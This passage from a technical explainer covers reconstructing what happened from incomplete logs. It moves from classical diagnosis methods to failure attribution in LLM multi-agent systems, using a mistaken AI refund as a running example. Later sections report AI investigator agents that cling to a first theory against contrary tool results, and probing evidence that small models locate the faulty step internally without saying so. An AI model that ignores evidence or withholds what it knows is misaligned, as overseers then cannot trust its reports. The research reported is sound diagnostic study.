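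Suppose a rover is ordered to drive from one location to another. The agent predicts the move, but the next observation shows the rover where it started. The algorithm finds the contradiction between the two entries and tries to repair it by inserting an event between them, deleting a predicted event, or changing its assumption about a hidden fact at the start. Here it deletes the move and must then explain why the move failed. The rover can move only if there is no sand pit at its starting point. The agent cannot observe pits, so it assumes one was there all along.

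Each repair may create a new contradiction, so the algorithm repeats the process and looks for the history that needs the fewest changes. It also adds any events that the revised history would have triggered, and rejects any history containing an event with no trigger. Being able to delete events also matters in the refund case, because a missed refresh is an event that should have happened and didn't. A search that could only add events would find it only if somebody had put the omission on the list.

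Molineaux and colleagues tested the agent on 25 random problems in each of two simulated worlds. It reached 78.7 per cent of its goals in the rover world and 76.0 per cent in the one with malfunctioning satellites. Without the explanation step, it reached 65.3 and 52.5 per cent. The experiments did not measure how often the inferred history was right. The agent adopts one of the shortest explanations and revises it if later observations contradict it. An investigator writing a final report may have no chance to make such revisions.

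A reconstructed history may also contain events unrelated to the outcome. In *Diagnosis as Computing Causal Chains from Event Traces*, Khan and Soutchanski (2018) filter these out by working backwards. They find the event that brought about the outcome, then the earlier events that made that event possible or effective. In a version of the dining philosophers, a standard puzzle about shared resources, one philosopher picks up two forks and eats, while another picks up a fork that the first doesn't need. The causal chain that explains why the first philosopher could eat leaves out the second philosopher's action.

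### When a hidden fault must show itself

All these methods can leave several candidates. For some systems, engineers can work out in advance whether the log will eventually contain enough information to identify the right one. They use a theory of discrete-event systems, which models a system as a set of states and the events that move it between them. The log records only some of these events, and faults are among those it omits.

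According to Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis (2018), in *On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems*, the theory grew partly out of work on heating and ventilation in the early 1990s. Such systems had few sensors, and technicians could not easily reach the parts. Sampath and colleagues published the central definition in 1995. A hidden fault f is diagnosable if there is a number n with the following property:

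If event f occurs and at least n more events follow, every possible history that leaves the same log also contains f.

In other words, the log becomes inconsistent with every fault-free history within a bounded number of events after the fault. Two histories that leave the same log are observationally equivalent, so no analysis of the log can tell them apart.

Suppose the routine that refreshes the shop's order list logs "start" and "finish" each time it runs. At some point its connection to the main database breaks without leaving a log entry.

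| Case | Events, with the hidden one in brackets | Log |
|---|---|---|
| No fault | start, finish, start, finish | start, finish, start, finish |
| Diagnosable fault | start, finish, [break], start, start | start, finish, start, start |
| Undiagnosable fault | start, finish, [break], start, finish | start, finish, start, finish |

In the diagnosable case, the routine logs "finish" only if the copy succeeded. Two starts in a row never occur in normal running, so the break shows in the log within two events. In the undiagnosable case, the routine logs "finish" whether or not it copied anything, so the log looks normal however long the routine keeps running.

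Engineers can test whether a fault is diagnosable before anything goes wrong. Lafortune and colleagues describe a method from the early 2000s that runs two copies of the model side by side, one with the fault and one without, and forces them to produce the same log. If the two copies can keep producing matching logs indefinitely, the fault is not diagnosable. The test takes polynomial time, so the work grows manageably with the size of the model. The original definition of diagnosability assumed that a system cannot run forever without logging anything.

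How soon the fault shows also matters. The lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) distinguish immediate, bounded and eventual detection. In one of their systems, an error always shows eventually, but the system may look normal for any number of steps first, so no fixed waiting time is long enough. If the operator deletes logs after 30 days, detection may come too late to be useful.

A log can also be enough to prove that an unrecorded event happened, but not when. *Formal Design of Asynchronous Fault Detection and Identification Components* (2015) gives two histories, a, p, b, q, c and a, q, b, p, c, in which only a, b and c are logged. Both produce the log a, b, c. If these are the only possible histories, p certainly occurred, but it could have come before or after b.

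All four explanations of the refund also fit the same log, but the shop could tell some of them apart in future by logging the order number that the memory store returns.

### Recovering what a program did

Programmers face the same problem when a customer sends them a log from a crash they cannot reproduce, but they have the great advantage of source code that specifies what can happen between two log messages. The tool SherLog (Yuan, Mai and colleagues, 2010) uses the code to work out which paths the program must, may or cannot have taken.

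One example is a bug in rmdir, a command that deletes empty directories. A user asked it to delete dir1/dir2/ and then the parent, dir1, but it deleted only the inner directory. The program logged three messages: that it was removing "dir1/dir2/", that it was removing "dir1/dir2", and that there was no such directory. Each message could have come from either of two lines of code, which gives eight combinations. Six of these contradict themselves. Some, for instance, require the option for detailed messages to be both on and off.

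One of the two remaining paths leads to the bug. To find the parent directory, the program cut the directory's name at its last slash. Since the name ended in a slash, this produced the same directory, which the program had already deleted.

SherLog gave useful information on all eight real failures in the evaluation, taking at most about 40 minutes for each. In one, the web proxy Squid failed to store certain icons. The tool found 57 paths that might have led to the relevant log message but only one that must have run, and that one pointed to a function that returned the wrong value. Yuan and colleagues caution that some failures leave no relevant message and others leave one too general to narrow the paths.

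*REPT* (Cui, Ge and colleagues, 2018) uses richer evidence. The processor records which instructions ran, with little slowdown, and the operating system saves the contents of memory when the program fails. Neither record contains the values that the program held along the way. REPT infers these by working through the instructions backwards and forwards until further passes yield no new values.

A simplified version of their example has two storage slots, X and Y, and three instructions. The final row shows what the investigator finds after the crash.

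| Moment | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first instruction | 2 | unknown |
| After "set Y to 1" | 2 | 1 |
| After "add Y to X" | 3 | 1 |
| After "set Y to 0" | 3 | 0 |

REPT first works backwards from the end, but it cannot recover the value Y had before the last instruction overwrote it. It then works forwards and finds that the first instruction set Y to 1. Using that value, it works backwards again and calculates that X was 2 before the addition. It cannot recover the original value of Y, because the first instruction overwrote it and nothing else in the record depends on it.

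In tests on real bugs, REPT recovered an average of 92 per cent of the values correctly, and Cui and colleagues judged it effective for 14 of 16 bugs. It tends to be less accurate for values further from the crash. For one bug in the Python programming language, with about 511,000 instructions between the defect and the crash, REPT recovered 76 per cent of the values, marked 24 per cent as unknown and got only 0.14 per cent wrong. This is useful to an investigator, because a value marked as unknown does less damage than a wrong one. *Reverse Debugging of Kernel Failures in Deployed Systems* (Ge, Niu and Cui, 2020) later extended the approach to the core of the operating system.

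### Repairing a log by cheapest alignment

Companies also keep logs of business procedures, such as paying an invoice or approving a loan. Here the model describes how the work should proceed, and analysts repair a log by finding the permitted sequence that matches it most closely. They call this match an alignment. To measure how close a match is, they count one mismatch for each model step with no log entry and one for each log entry with no model step.

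Suppose a shop's procedure allows two sequences of events. A successful refund consists of a request, a look-up, an approval and a payment. An unsuccessful one consists of a request and a refusal. The log contains a request, a look-up and a payment.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | request | look-up | no entry | payment |
| Model | request | look-up | approval | payment |

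This alignment requires one change, adding the missing approval. Matching the log to the unsuccessful sequence would require three, because the analyst would have to add a refusal and dismiss both the look-up and the payment as mistaken entries. The repair with the fewest changes therefore inserts an approval.

But perhaps nobody approved the refund. The alignment inserts an approval because the procedure requires one, even though a payment without approval may be what the investigator is looking for. The cost of 1 shows only that the log and the procedure differ. To allow for a skipped approval, the analyst has to add that sequence to the model. The log would then match the model with a cost of 0, and the repaired history would no longer include an approval. In both cases the analyst's choice of model determines the result, so an inserted step is a hypothesis to check against other evidence.

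### Where the list of possible events comes from

All of these methods need a list of the possible events and their effects. SherLog gets its list from the source code and REPT from the known effects of processor instructions. Molineaux and colleagues gave their agent the rules of its simulated worlds, and left incomplete models of events to future work. If the wrong refund was caused by something the shop never thought of, the search will still return its four explanations, without indicating that the true one is missing.

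A language model does not come with such a list. Its developer has the code that runs it, but that code performs the same kinds of arithmetic whether or not the model reads an order number correctly. No line in it specifies that a document naming order B makes the model choose B. That rule is the shop's guess about how the model behaves, and the model might follow the document on one run and ignore it on the next.

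The shop could fall back on a weaker rule, that the model may choose any order. Baral and colleagues include a similar wildcard event for ordinary components, called "break", which can account for an otherwise unexplained fault. But a wildcard for the model would be consistent with every possible refund, so it would not imply any particular one, and no log could rule it out. To get a more informative rule, the shop would need evidence about this specific model, from running it again or studying the trained network.

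The older methods still work on the parts of the agent that people wrote, such as the memory store and the cached order list. With better records, the shop could use these methods to find out whether the model ever received order B's number from either of those parts or from a document. If it did not, misreading would be the only listed explanation left.

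## Choosing between the simplest and the most probable explanation

The shop now has four explanations for the wrong refund and needs to decide which to pursue first. Many people would start with the simplest. But "simplest" can mean two things, and neither is the same as "most probable":

- An explanation is minimal, as before, if it contains no unnecessary event.
- An explanation has the fewest events if no other explanation has a smaller number.
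- An explanation is the most probable if, given the log and everything else the investigator knows, no other is more likely to be true.

Papers on diagnosis often call an explanation with the fewest events a "minimum" diagnosis, which is easy to misread as "minimal".

The textbook section *Abduction* gives an example in which the simplest explanation may not be the most probable. A patient is wheezing and has a fever. Influenza would explain both symptoms. Alternatively, smoking would explain the wheezing and some other infection would explain the fever. Both explanations are minimal, because removing any part of either would leave a symptom unexplained. Influenza involves the fewest events, but the other explanation may be more probable if the patient smokes heavily and there is little flu about.

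Insisting on a minimal explanation, one with no unnecessary events, is fairly safe, though insisting on the fewest events is riskier. Dropping an unnecessary event never makes an explanation less probable, because two events can't both happen more often than either one does.

### Conflicts and hitting sets

Raymond Reiter's *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles* (1987) presents a general method for finding minimal diagnoses. The method starts with a description of how a system should work and an observation that contradicts it. The investigator looks for conflict sets, which are sets of components that cannot all be working, so each must contain at least one faulty component. A hitting set includes at least one member of every conflict set, and the minimal hitting sets are exactly the minimal diagnoses. *How should I compute my candidates?* (2022) still relies on this "hitting-set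 property".

Course notes from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, apply the method to a five-gate circuit that adds three binary digits. In this example, the inputs are 1, 0 and 1.

| Gate | When it should output 1 | Correct output here |
|---|---|---|
| X1 | The first two digits differ | 1 |
| X2 | X1's output differs from the third digit | 0 |
| A1 | The first two digits are both 1 | 0 |
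| A2 | X1's output and the third digit are both 1 | 1 |
| O1 | A1 or A2 outputs 1 | 1 |

The inputs add up to 2, which is 10 in binary. O1 outputs the first digit and X2 the second. The circuit gives 01, so both digits are wrong.

If X1 and X2 were both working, X2 would output 0. It outputs 1, so {X1, X2} is a conflict set. If X1, A2 and O1 were all working, O1 would output 1. It outputs 0, so {X1, A2, O1} is another. X1 belongs to both sets, so a fault in X1 alone could explain both wrong outputs. If X1 is working, X2 must be faulty, along with either A2 or O1. The minimal diagnoses are therefore {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}.

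The refund works the same way. Suppose the memory store, the documents and the model's reading were all in order. The agent could then have chosen order B only if staff had renumbered the orders and the cached copy had not refreshed. This gives two conflict sets of assumptions:

- The memory, documents and reading were correct, and nobody renumbered the orders.
- The memory, documents and reading were correct, and the copy refreshed.

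An investigator can resolve both conflicts by rejecting any one of the three assumptions they share, or the last assumption in each. These four options are the shop's four explanations.

### When fewer events means more probable

Hitting sets don't indicate which diagnosis to check first. De Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, presented a program called the General Diagnostic Engine that ranks the candidates by probability. It assumes that components fail independently. The prior probability of a candidate C is then

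P(C) = (the product of pᵢ for every fault i in C) × (the product of 1 − pⱼ for every fault j outside C),

where pᵢ is the probability of fault i. The program multiplies this by the probability that C would produce the observations, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1.

Suppose there are n possible events and each has the same probability p. A history in which k particular events happened and the others did not has probability pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Adding one more event replaces a factor of 1 − p with a factor of p, so it multiplies the probability by

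p / (1 − p).

If each gate in the circuit has a 1 per cent chance of being faulty (p = 0.01), and a faulty gate always outputs the wrong digit, {X1} is 99 times as probable as each of {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. It has about a 98 per cent chance of being right.

Counting events is a good shortcut when the events are independent, rare and about equally likely. If each event has a probability p of 0.5, adding one doesn't change the probability of the history, and if p is higher, adding one makes the history more probable. The shortcut also compares explanations only one at a time. A complicated system might have one explanation with a single event and 99 explanations with two. At p = 0.01, the single-event explanation would still be the best guess, but it would be only as likely as the other 99 combined.

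When the probabilities differ, each event i multiplies the total by its own pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ). An explanation with two common events can then easily be more probable than one with a single rare event, as in the refund case.

### Ranking the four refund explanations

The memory fault is a single event with a prior probability of 0.02. The stale-copy explanation needs two events, with a joint probability of 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06. Both explanations are minimal, but if we chose the one with fewer events, we would pick the memory fault, even though it is only a third as probable.

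To find the probabilities after seeing the log, the shop first calculates how often a run of this kind would produce it. Each explanation is enough to produce the log, so the log fails to appear only if all four are false:

1 − (0.98 × 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.94) ≈ 0.0926.

Dividing each prior by 0.0926 gives the final column.

| Explanation | Number of events | Prior probability | Probability given the log |
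|---|---|---|---|
| Stale copy | 2 | 0.06 | 65% |
| Memory fault | 1 | 0.02 | 22% |
| Misleading document | 1 | 0.01 | 11% |
| Misreading | 1 | 0.005 | 5% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because two explanations can both be true of the same run. The stale-copy explanation is more probable than all the single-event explanations combined, but it has about a one-in-three chance of being wrong.

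The comparison also depends on whether an explanation rules out other events. The table gives the probability that the named events happened, regardless of what else happened. If each explanation means that only its named events happened, the stale copy is 5.25 times as probable as the memory fault, rather than three times. This is because a memory fault with no renumbering and no missed refresh is less common than a memory fault in general. The order stays the same here, but investigators should choose which comparison to make before they calculate.

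A quick check might change the ranking more than a better calculation would. The shop could ask staff whether anyone renumbered the orders that morning. On these figures, there is about a 74 per cent chance that they say yes, which would raise the probability of the stale-copy explanation to 88 per cent. If they say no, that explanation is ruled out and the memory fault becomes the most probable, at 58 per cent. De Kleer and Williams's program similarly chooses its next measurement by estimating which one would reduce the uncertainty most.

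### How long the change had to happen

Prior probabilities should also reflect how long the record was silent. Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang work this out for their two cats, Albert and Bart, one of which had got into the garden. If a cat has probability ε of leaving in any given minute, its chance of leaving at some point in n minutes is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ,

which is close to nε when ε is very small. Albert had 20 minutes in which to leave and Bart had 5. If they are equally restless, the probability is 4/5 that the cat in the garden is Albert. If Bart is four times as restless, the two are equally likely.

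The same reasoning distinguishes between the three minimal explanations in the paper's more abstract example, where facts a, b and c may have changed between observations. If all three facts are equally unlikely to change, the explanation in which a changed over a 10-unit interval has a probability of about 2/3, and the one in which b changed over a 5-unit interval has a probability of about 1/3. The explanation in which both a and c changed has a probability near zero, although it is just as minimal as the others.

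Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lang show that minimal explanations hold nearly all the probability only if changes are rare over the whole period. If a cat has a 5 per cent chance of leaving each minute, multiplying that chance by the number of minutes gives a 100 per cent chance that it will have left within 20 minutes, while the correct figure is 64 per cent. The cat might also have left and come back, so the probability of a history with extra changes is no longer negligible.

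The paper's model assumes that the chance of a change doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. The paper gives a bus that comes every 15 minutes as an example where this assumption fails. It would also fail for an order list that refreshes every hour, so the shop should use the refresh schedule if it has one.

### Objections to the ranking

The most serious problem is that events often share a cause. Roos and Witteveen, in *Models and Methods for Plan Diagnosis*, consider a plan in which every driving step that uses a particular vehicle goes wrong, probably because the vehicle is faulty. If there are ten such steps and each fails independently one time in a hundred, the chance of all ten failing is 10⁻²⁰, far smaller than the chance of a breakdown. Adding the vehicle to the list of possible causes fixes this, because one fault can then explain all ten failures.

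Dependence could also change the refund ranking. The shop should multiply 0.30 by the rate of missed refreshes on mornings when staff have renumbered the orders, not by the general rate. If renumbering overloads the system and makes the refresh fail four times in five, the joint probability rises to 0.24. If it triggers a special refresh that fails once in a hundred, the joint probability falls to 0.003, and the stale copy becomes the least likely of the four.

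A second objection is that nobody knows the priors for a new kind of AI failure. A payment company may have years of data on database faults, but hardly any on how often a recently released model misreads an order number. One reply is to calculate how wrong a prior would have to be to change the decision. The memory fault would need a prior of 0.06, three times the shop's estimate, to end up as probable as the stale copy. If the shop can't rule that out, it should keep both explanations under consideration.

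The shop can also reserve some probability for causes that nobody has listed. If it gives them a combined prior of 0.02, the chance that one of them was involved, given the log, is 18 per cent, and the chance that the stale copy was involved falls from 65 to 54 per cent. The prior of 0.02 is a guess, but leaving out unlisted causes is the same as setting their prior to zero.

In *Abduction As Belief Revision*, Boutilier and Becher rank possible situations by plausibility, without using numbers. Rain and a sprinkler each explain wet grass, and either alone is preferable to both together. An exploding tanker truck would also explain it, but would be far more surprising than the wet grass. They treat counting faults as a special case of this ranking, suitable when several failures at once are unlikely. Such a ranking helps when the order is obvious. In the refund case, knowing that a memory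 fault is rarer than a renumbering and rarer than a missed refresh isn't enough to decide whether it is rarer than both together, so somebody would have to judge that directly.

With enough runs, investigators can estimate some of the missing numbers. Abreu and van Gemund's *Diagnosing Intermittent Faults Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* describes a way to estimate how often a faulty component still behaves correctly, by choosing the rate that makes the observed results most probable. If a misleading document is the only suspect in ten runs and three of them go wrong, the method estimates that the agent gets the order right 70 per cent of the time despite the document. But an incident may supply only one run. If that run fails, the method would estimate that the document always misleads the agent, which is far too strong a conclusion from one case.

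The log itself may also be wrong. Perhaps the payment service refunded order A but recorded order B, and the shop's check read that record. The usual methods rely on observations being correct, so they would miss this explanation. Investigators can include it by listing a false entry as another possible event. If a false entry has a prior of 0.001, its probability given the log is about 1 per cent, and the customer's bank statement could show whether the entry is false. If an agent reads its own log later in a run, a false entry can cause a failure as well as mislead investigators.

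Finally, the search is computationally hard. Thomas Eiter and Georg Gottlob showed in the 1990s that, for rules in ordinary propositional logic, even deciding whether an explanation exists is harder than the notoriously difficult NP-complete problems, unless a widely held conjecture is false. With 100 possible events, there are about 10³⁰ sets to consider. Only 5,051 of those sets have two events or fewer, so programs often start with small or probable sets and stop early. This is a sensible way to save time, but if a program stops before checking larger sets, its failure to find an explanation among them is not evidence against one.

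### The most informative diagnosis

Roos and Witteveen propose a different preference. They study plans that are still running, where people want to know which later results they can rely on. In their model, when a step fails, its outputs become unpredictable, and so does anything that later steps compute from them.

In one example, a plan changes five values and one of them is wrong. Any of three steps could be responsible. If the earliest one failed, none of the five final values is predictable. If the middle one failed, two are still predictable, and if the latest one failed, three are. Each diagnosis blames one step, so we can't choose between them by minimality or by counting failures. Roos and Witteveen prefer to blame the latest step, because that leaves the most values predictable.

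Their algorithm starts from the wrong values and works backwards to the last step that changed each one. It then drops any step that another suspected step would already have disrupted. This takes polynomial time, whereas finding a diagnosis with the fewest events is hard even in their simple model.

An informative diagnosis isn't necessarily likely, however. This method tends to identify a late step as the cause, but Wang and colleagues estimated that failures in multi-agent systems typically originate in the first fifth of the run. It could also falsely reassure the shop, because a single misreading casts doubt on only one refund, while a stale order list casts doubt on every refund since the renumbering. Assuming a misreading allows more confident predictions, but until the shop has checked the other refunds, it would be safer to assume that the list was stale.

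### AI investigators that keep their first theory

A ranking of explanations is useful only if the investigator revises it when new evidence arrives. Investigators sometimes have to give up their first explanation, as Anthropic did when it investigated the 2026 incidents with Claude models. Companies increasingly use language models to investigate failures, and these models can be slow to revise their explanations.

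*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,000 simulated diagnoses by six open-weight models. Each model received alerts caused by a single fault in one of two cloud systems and had to propose three ranked explanations. The best model's three explanations included the correct component and fault type in 36 per cent of cases on one system and 9 per cent on the other.

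GPT-5 then labelled 3,073 of the reasoning traces for 16 kinds of mistake. One was anchoring, or settling on a hypothesis early without exploring other plausible ones. Another was failing to update a belief. For example, a model might identify the Redis database as the cause, receive a tool result showing that Redis was normal, and still give it as the cause in the final answer. Traces with either mistake reached the correct diagnosis little more than half as often as traces without it, a difference of at least 15 percentage points.

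*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) cites this study as showing that agents rarely change an early theory. The figures from Riddell and colleagues support a narrower claim, that these mistakes are correlated with wrong answers, and difficult cases might cause both. GPT-5 was also instructed not to mark a mistake solely because a model disagreed with the true answer, which suggests that it had access to that answer and may have graded wrong diagnoses more harshly. The models tested were also much weaker than today's best.

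More recent models still have related problems. Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, studied 5,000 diagnostic runs, most of them with a Qwen model from February 2026 and the rest with Claude Sonnet 4.6. In one run, the agent reached the faulty service but didn't inspect its measurements, then went back and blamed the service with the visible symptom. Lu and colleagues built an add-on that grounds the agent's reasoning in evidence and verifies its conclusions. In further tests, it raised the share of correct first answers by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points, depending on the model, agent software and set of incidents.

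Seegers and colleagues tried to prevent anchoring by controlling which AI analysts see the first suggested cause. They studied 12 past software failures in Volvo's driverless mining trucks. The person who reports a failure often suggests a cause, and in early tests a single AI agent tended to adopt it. The new system removes the suggested cause from the ticket and gives that suggestion to one AI analyst, which must look for evidence both for and against it. The other analysts work separately, using a neutral description of what happened.

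In one case, a truck with a reduced speed limit sometimes drove onto the edge of a ramp that it should have avoided. This happened because the truck had briefly exceeded a speed threshold, which switched off its search for undrivable terrain. The reporter blamed the speed control, and the single agent did the same in all three of its hypotheses. An analyst that had never seen the reporter's theory found the actual cause. In another case, only the analyst that had the reporter's theory found the right explanation, so discarding such theories would also have been a mistake.

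The system put the faulty file in its top three hypotheses in 10 of the 12 cases, and the single agent did so in 8. The system's median cost per incident was $8.69, compared with $0.94 for the single agent. The two-case difference could easily be chance, and finding the right file doesn't guarantee the right explanation. One expert accepted at least one of the top three explanations in 9 cases, but the other did so in only 4.

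The system also ranks a hypothesis higher when several analysts reach it independently. This lowered the rank of the correct explanation of the ramp incident, which only one analyst had found, and it came third. The analysts' agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they use the same model and start from the same extracted timeline. Seegers and colleagues warn that the extraction step looks for anomalies and can overlook a message that never arrived. In the refund case, the missed refresh could be absent from the timeline for that reason, and every analyst might then agree on a memory fault.

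## Locating the decisive step when parts of the trace are missing

Failure attribution means identifying the component and the step responsible for a failed run. The shop in the refund case had only three log entries and had to work out what happened between them. A developer with a proper trace often has too many candidates instead, because the trace may list hundreds of steps and several may look wrong. The step the investigator identifies as responsible is called the decisive step, and researchers define it in two ways.

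### Two definitions of the decisive step

Suppose the shop splits its refunds among several agents and moves its check to before the payment. One run goes like this:

| Step | Component | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planner | Asks for a refund of order A |
| 2 | Look-up agent | Reports order B's number as order A's |
| 3 | Payment agent | Drafts a refund using that number |
| 4 | Checker | Compares the draft with the request and wrongly approves it |
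| 5 | Payment service | Refunds order B |

One definition picks the earliest error whose correction would have saved the run. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it in roughly this form:

i* = the smallest i such that correcting step i turns the failure into a success.

Correcting step 2 would have led to the right refund, and correcting step 4 would have stopped the wrong one. Under the definition, the decisive step is the earlier of the two, step 2.

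The other definition picks the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, write it as

t* = the smallest t such that every possible continuation after step t ends in failure.

After step 2 the run could still have succeeded, because the checker's job was to catch this kind of error. The checker missed it at step 4 and that chance was lost, so step 4 is decisive. The paper's own example has the same form, with an agent making up a fact and a verifier missing it two steps later.

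An investigator looking for the origin of the fault needs the definition based on correction. The definition based on inevitability is more useful for finding a safeguard that failed, but it is too strict if taken literally. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a later agent nearly always has some small chance of noticing a mistake. In practice, Chen and colleagues treat an error as recoverable while some later component has the explicit job of checking for it, so the label depends on the system's design as well as on what happened. If nobody had told the checker to compare order numbers, the decisive step would move back to step 2.

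*AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) also looks for the first failure from which a run doesn't recover. It compares its labels with those of Who&When, the benchmark from the 2025 paper *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. In one run, the Who&When label marks a failure that the coordinating agent got past by switching from a web-browsing agent to a file-reading one. The run became unrecoverable only later, after an error involving a made-up file or path. Correcting the earlier failure would probably not have prevented the later one, so the Who&When label looks doubtful under either definition.

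### How automated methods search a trace

Barke and colleagues' annotators spent 62.5 hours labelling 170 failed runs, or about 22 minutes each. Most research therefore tries to give the job to a language model. The Who&When paper tested three ways of prompting one:

- All at once: the model reads the whole trace and names a step.
- Step by step: the model sees one more step at a time, and the search stops when it judges that the latest step contains the error.
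- Binary search: the model says which half of the trace contains the error, then which half of that half, until one step is left.

With the step-by-step method, the model judges each step before seeing what followed, so it may stop at an error that the agents later corrected. Binary search needs few questions, but every answer has to be right. A trace of 32 steps takes five questions, and a model that answers each one correctly 80 per cent of the time will find the right step only 33 per cent of the time.

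All three methods can mistake a symptom for the cause. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, an agent clicks the wrong link and lands on an irrelevant page, then spends the following steps on recovery attempts that also go wrong. The click looks ordinary and the recovery attempts look terrible. Their method, SOAP, gives each step a score for how unusual it looks inside a language model, then adds some of the later steps' scores to the earlier steps they depended on:

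new score of step i = own score + γ × (weighted average score of later steps).

The weights come from the model's attention to step i as it processes each later step, and γ sets how strongly the later steps count.

AgentRx, Barke and colleagues' method, looks for broken rules. A model writes some rules from the tools' specifications and the company's policies, and others from what has already happened in the run. Each rule has a condition for when it applies and a test that must then pass. In one run, an AI shop assistant looked up a product and told the customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. The relevant rule's test counted the options in the tool's reply and got a different number. AgentRx lists such violations with their evidence, and a model uses the list to choose the decisive step.

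With GPT-5, the best version of AgentRx named exactly the right step in 43 per cent of runs on retail tasks, up from 30 per cent, and in 36 per cent on web and file tasks, up from 33 per cent. On a set of cloud-service incidents it named the right step in 83 per cent of runs, but those runs had a median of three steps and GPT-5 alone scored 80 per cent. A broken rule can also be a symptom of an earlier mistake. In one run, the coordinating agent wrongly assumed that a PDF had downloaded, but AgentRx attributed the failure to a content filter that blocked the agent much later, at step 51.

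Other methods draw a graph of how information moved through the run. Liao and colleagues add an arrow from one step to another if the later step used something that the earlier one produced. Their program follows the arrows backwards from the visible failure to find the steps that could have contributed to it. A model then reads those steps in order and marks where an error entered, where it was passed on and where an agent corrected it. The program also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without making progress. This leaves at most four candidates, and the model judges whether repairing each one would have prevented the failure, without re-running anything.

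Chen and colleagues point out that a list of outputs shows the order of events, but not what each component read before it acted. If the log leaves out the inputs, an arrow from the look-up agent to the payment agent is a guess.

*Abduct, Act, Predict* (West, Weng and colleagues, 2025) is named after a standard procedure for counterfactuals, which is to infer the hidden circumstances from the evidence, change one event and predict what would have followed. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, classify its method as causal counterfactual reasoning. Methods such as AgenTracer go further by learning from runs that researchers have altered and replayed.

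### Searching again

In a long trace, it is easy to settle on the first plausible error, as the AI investigators in the previous section did with their first theory. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, tried to prevent this by prompting the model three more times after its first answer. Each time, they asked it to challenge that answer and look for evidence it had not yet read. In a control version, they only asked it to reconsider.

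The test covered 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens. The score was F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false labels. Claude Opus 4.8 improved from 0.47 to 0.61 with the extra searching, but only to 0.48 when asked to reconsider. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.36 to 0.57 either way, so on this set, telling it to look for new evidence helped no more than asking it to reconsider.

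The extra prompts hurt performance on short traces, lowering GPT-5.5's score on the shorter Who&When runs from 0.52 to 0.44. The model had already read nearly everything, so asking it to challenge its answer mostly made it abandon correct answers. Voting was also a poor substitute for searching. On another set of long traces, the majority answer from four independent attempts by Opus 4.8 scored lower than a single attempt and cost about four times as much.

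### Scores on Who&When

Who&When has 184 failed runs. In 126 of them, an algorithm assembled the team of agents, and these runs are short, averaging about nine steps. The other 58 come from a hand-crafted team and are much longer. According to Chen and colleagues, the 2025 methods using GPT-4o identified the right agent in 51 to 54 per cent of runs but the right step in only about 13 per cent. On the short runs, their step accuracy may have been no better than chance. Liao and colleagues list scores of 16 to 18 per cent for the three prompting methods and 19 per cent for picking a step at random.

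Scores had risen a good deal by late 2026. The table gives some of the highest.

| Runs | Model and method | Right step | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52% | Zheng and colleagues |
| Short | GPT-4o with an information graph | 50% | Liao and colleagues |
| Short | Qwen3.5-9B with SOAP | 48% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Long | Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 39% | Zheng and colleagues |
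| Long | Qwen3.5-9B with SOAP | 34% | Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues |
| Long | GPT-4o with an information graph | 33% | Liao and colleagues |

A newer model with a plain prompt did about as well as an elaborate method built on an older model. The studies used different parts of the benchmark, so small differences between their results mean little. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for the long runs are consistent with testing only 28 runs, in which case Opus 4.8 beat its successor, Opus 5, by one run.

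A perfect score would also be hard to interpret, because many labels for the long runs overlook the content-filter crashes described earlier. A method that correctly identified a crash as the cause would lose marks.

### Do models find the step without naming it?

In an October 2026 study, Zheng and colleagues tested whether small models fail at this task because they can't identify the decisive step or because they don't report it. They took seven open models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and recorded their activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it reads. They then trained a linear probe, a simple formula that scores each step from its activations, and took the highest-scoring step as the probe's answer.

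On the short runs, the probes found the right step in 37 to 48 per cent of cases, while the best prompt for each model found it in 11 to 24 per cent. On the long runs, the probes found it in 18 to 29 per cent of cases and the best prompts in 4 to 18 per cent. Zheng and colleagues call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. They also found parts of each network that tended to attend to the decisive step, and used them to push the model's answer towards that step. This method, which they call grafting, beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs, though it usually did less well than the probes.

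The name implies more than the experiment shows. The probes were trained on runs in which people had labelled the decisive step, but the prompted models were not. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a much simpler program, also trained on labelled runs, that uses no neural network, only the words and letter sequences in each step. The program found the right step in 37 per cent of the short Who&When runs. That matches the weakest probes, although the two studies divided the data differently. Some of the probes' success may therefore come from learning which kinds of wording annotators tend to mark.

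Duan and colleagues' program also ranked the right step in its top three in 78 per cent of those runs, which could be good enough for the kind of triage Jarmak describes.

### TraceElephant and the value of full traces

Who&When records what each agent produced but not what it received. Chen and colleagues judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When from outputs alone. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, to measure how much the missing information helps with attribution.

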